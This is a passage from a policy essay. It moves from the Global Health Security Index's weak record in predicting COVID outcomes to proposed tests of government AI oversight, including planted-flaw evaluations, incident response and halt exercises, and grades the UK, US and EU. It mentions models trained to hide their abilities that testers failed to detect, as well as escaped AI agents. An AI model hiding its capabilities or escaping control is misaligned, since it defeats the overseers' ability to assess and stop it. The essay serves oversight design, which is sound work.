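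Early studies found that this was part of a pattern. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' index scores and how quickly they detected the disease or their death rates. The same was true of scores from the Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts assess a country for WHO. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* compared OECD countries and found that the index had overrated some high scorers and underrated some low ones. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that in several other studies, countries with higher scores had more deaths.

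Defenders of the index reply that these studies were done too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger EU countries and Britain at several dates. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). The virus may have reached well-connected countries first, and vaccines may later have helped the best-prepared ones most. But a correlation of −0.55 means that the scores account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in death rates, and the comparison covers only Europe.

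The other defence is that countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, while richer countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* measured deaths 300 days after each country's first case. Reported death rates had no clear link with the index. After the researchers adjusted for missing data and age, each 10 per cent on the index was associated with a death rate 10.3 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range from no reduction to 19.5 per cent. At 100 days, the adjusted reduction was larger, about 16 per cent.

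These adjustments are reasonable, but researchers made them after the pandemic had cast doubt on the index, and the result depends heavily on them. Some later work also uses scores from 2021. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats these scores as a stable feature that countries had before the pandemic, although the scores were compiled during it. Such scores can't show that anyone predicted the outcome in 2019.

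The evidence best supports the view that preparation probably saved some lives, but that preparedness scores were a poor guide to which countries would do well. The scores covered laws, laboratories and plans better than they covered whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a large research group, reported in the *Lancet* that trust in government and in other people was more clearly linked to low infection rates than preparedness scores were. AI oversight has a similar weakness, since the American government had competent testers in June 2026 but apparently took little notice of them when it stopped Fable.

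### Existing indices of AI readiness

The best-known index is Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Its 2024 edition ranked 188 governments on 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first in this one too. The index mainly measures how well governments could use AI in public services, so a country scores higher if it has an AI strategy and a strong technology industry.

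The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It mostly measures whether an economy can benefit from AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI compares 138 countries on human rights, laws and government action. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a country find gaps in its laws and institutions without ranking it against others. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index deals directly with frontier AI, but it grades companies rather than governments.

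None of these indices measures whether a government can test a frontier model, investigate an escaped AI agent or carry out an order to stop a model. A country could score well on all of them without employing anyone who could run a realistic hacking test.

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer in November 2026 with a list of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The missing pieces include risk thresholds, legal access to models, independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. Most of the gaps are missing laws, however, and laws are still inputs. Even if Parliament filled all ten, somebody would have to find out whether officials could use their new powers.

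### Five tests, applied to December 2026

A short list of tests could cover the four tasks of oversight. The first two tests concern understanding what models can do, and each of the others concerns one of the remaining tasks.

- **Evaluation before release.** For the past six months, testers have finished a written evaluation of every new frontier model from the leading developers before the public could use it.
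- **Planted flaw.** Testers reliably find dangerous abilities or hidden instructions that an outside team has put into some of the models they receive.
- **Reasoned decision.** Officials judge each model against a standard that they published beforehand, and explain the outcome.
- **Incident response.** The agency learns of a serious incident, real or staged, and warns the people at risk within 24 hours of the first report.
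- **Halt exercise.** Without advance notice of the date, officials and a developer restrict a model for the right users within a few hours, while essential services switch to a substitute.

The grades in this table are an illustration based on public facts as of early December 2026, and no official body has made or endorsed them. A real event can count in place of an exercise.

| Test | UK | US | EU |
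|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Partly met: AISI tested Mythos and Fable in time, but lost access to new American models for at least 17 days | Partly met: officials tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch, but companies take part voluntarily | No public evidence: the AI Office can demand access, but no evaluation appears to be public |
| Planted flaw | Not met: AISI's testers could not reliably spot models trained to hide their abilities | No public evidence | No public evidence |
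| Reasoned decision | Not met: the government has set no risk thresholds | Not met: the administration had not published its framework by 13 October | Partly met: the AI Act and its code set out duties in advance, but no decision on a model appears to be public |
| Incident response | Not met: developers have no general duty to report | Partly met: some states require reports, but California's law missed the attack on Hugging Face | Partly met: OpenAI reported that attack, but it is unclear how fast the office acted |
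| Halt exercise | Not met: ministers have no general power to withdraw a model | Partly met: two models were offline within five hours of a real order, but cyber defenders lost them too | Untested: the power dates from August, and no recall appears to have followed |

Some of these grades are debatable. The American order was fast, and stopping two real models is arguably harder than any exercise, but a full pass would be too generous because the order's legal basis was doubtful and it had no plan for essential users. In Britain, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to ask the AI minister in September which reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that even well-informed MPs didn't know of a clear rule.

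None of the three governments fully passes any test. If a full pass earned one point and a partial pass half a point, the United States would score 1.5 out of 5, the EU 1 and Britain 0.5. Britain would come last, although AISI may well have the best testers of the three, because most of its failures come from missing laws and standards. Adding two more tests of technical skill could put it first. It would be more useful to publish each result separately and, as WHO does, judge a government's readiness by its weakest task.

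Britain also gets a worse grade than the others on the planted-flaw test because AISI tried something like it and published the result. Few agencies would volunteer for a test if they could avoid a bad grade by never taking it, so an untried test should count as a failed one in decisions about lifting a hold.

Some of the models in the planted-flaw test should have no flaw, or testers could pass by calling every model dangerous. Testers who find ten flaws out of ten might have been lucky. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they find at least nine in ten, they would have to find 29 in a row. Using small open-weight models would keep the cost down, though flaws in the largest models may be harder to find.

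A halt exercise shouldn't cut off real customers. A developer could set up a copy of its model with simulated users in several countries, and officials could order the developer to block one kind of request or one group of users. The developer would agree to the rules in advance but not know the date. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies are already preparing for worst-case scenarios, so they may be willing to help.

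### Who should judge?

An agency can start by assessing itself, as medicines and nuclear regulators do, but someone else should decide whether it passes. The agency and its minister both have a conflict of interest, and so do developers, who want their next models released. A legislature's audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office or Britain's National Audit Office, is more independent. These offices know how to check records and time an exercise, but they would need outside experts to plant a convincing flaw for the agency to find.

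Foreign safety institutes could supply those experts. AISI could prepare flawed models for the American centre to test, and Singapore's institute could do the same for AISI. The foreign testers might be too lenient for diplomatic reasons, particularly if they depended on the host country for access to models. A mixed panel would reduce this problem, with foreign testers designing the exercise and the national audit office publishing the result.

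International standards may be coming. The Prime Minister's Office says that AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of his four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Countries could agree to demonstrate this ability in exercises that others observe. If AISI writes the standards, someone other than AISI should assess whether Britain meets them.

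International bodies can come under pressure too. The World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of business regulations, in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data to improve China's position. An AI assessment that could affect when products worth billions of dollars are released would attract at least as much pressure. Publishing the evidence for each grade, apart from details that would help attackers, would make such changes easier to spot.

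### How agencies could cheat

Agencies learn to satisfy the measures they are judged by. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had changed some recorded response times to bring them under the limit. An agency overseeing AI could likewise start timing its evaluations late, leave difficult models off its list, or shorten its evaluations to finish before release.

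Assessors could make this harder by taking times from the developers' records as well as the agency's, and by choosing the models themselves. They could repeat part of an evaluation to check whether the testers missed anything important. They should also change the planted flaws each time, because an agency that knew what to look for would soon become good at finding only those flaws.

Some officials might prefer to fail a readiness assessment. An agency could use a poor result to ask for a bigger budget, and a government that wanted to keep a hold in place could let its testers struggle. An end date for the hold would limit the second problem. Assessors could also report whether a failure came from a lack of skill, money, legal power or effort, so that legislators would know whom to blame.

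### How the bar should rise

A pass should apply only to models about as strong as those the agency has shown it can handle. WHO can reassess a medicines regulator every few years because the work changes slowly. At METR's latest rate, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete roughly triples in six months. An annual assessment could therefore certify testers on models much weaker than the ones they would face next. A pass could lapse after six months, or sooner if a developer produced a clearly stronger model.

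The tests should also become harder as the dangers change. For a model that can help an amateur hacker, it may be enough to evaluate it before release and be able to withdraw it within a few hours. For agents that can attack other computers on their own, a few hours could be too slow, so officials and developers would need to show that they can detect an escape and stop it within minutes. If models could build their own successors with little human help, testers would need to work inside the company during training.

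Outside teams should also keep the planted flaws up to date by using the newest methods to hide them. At some point every agency might fail, whatever its budget, because nobody has invented a method that would find the flaws. A readiness condition would then delay models at that level until the science improved, even if the government had done everything else on the list.
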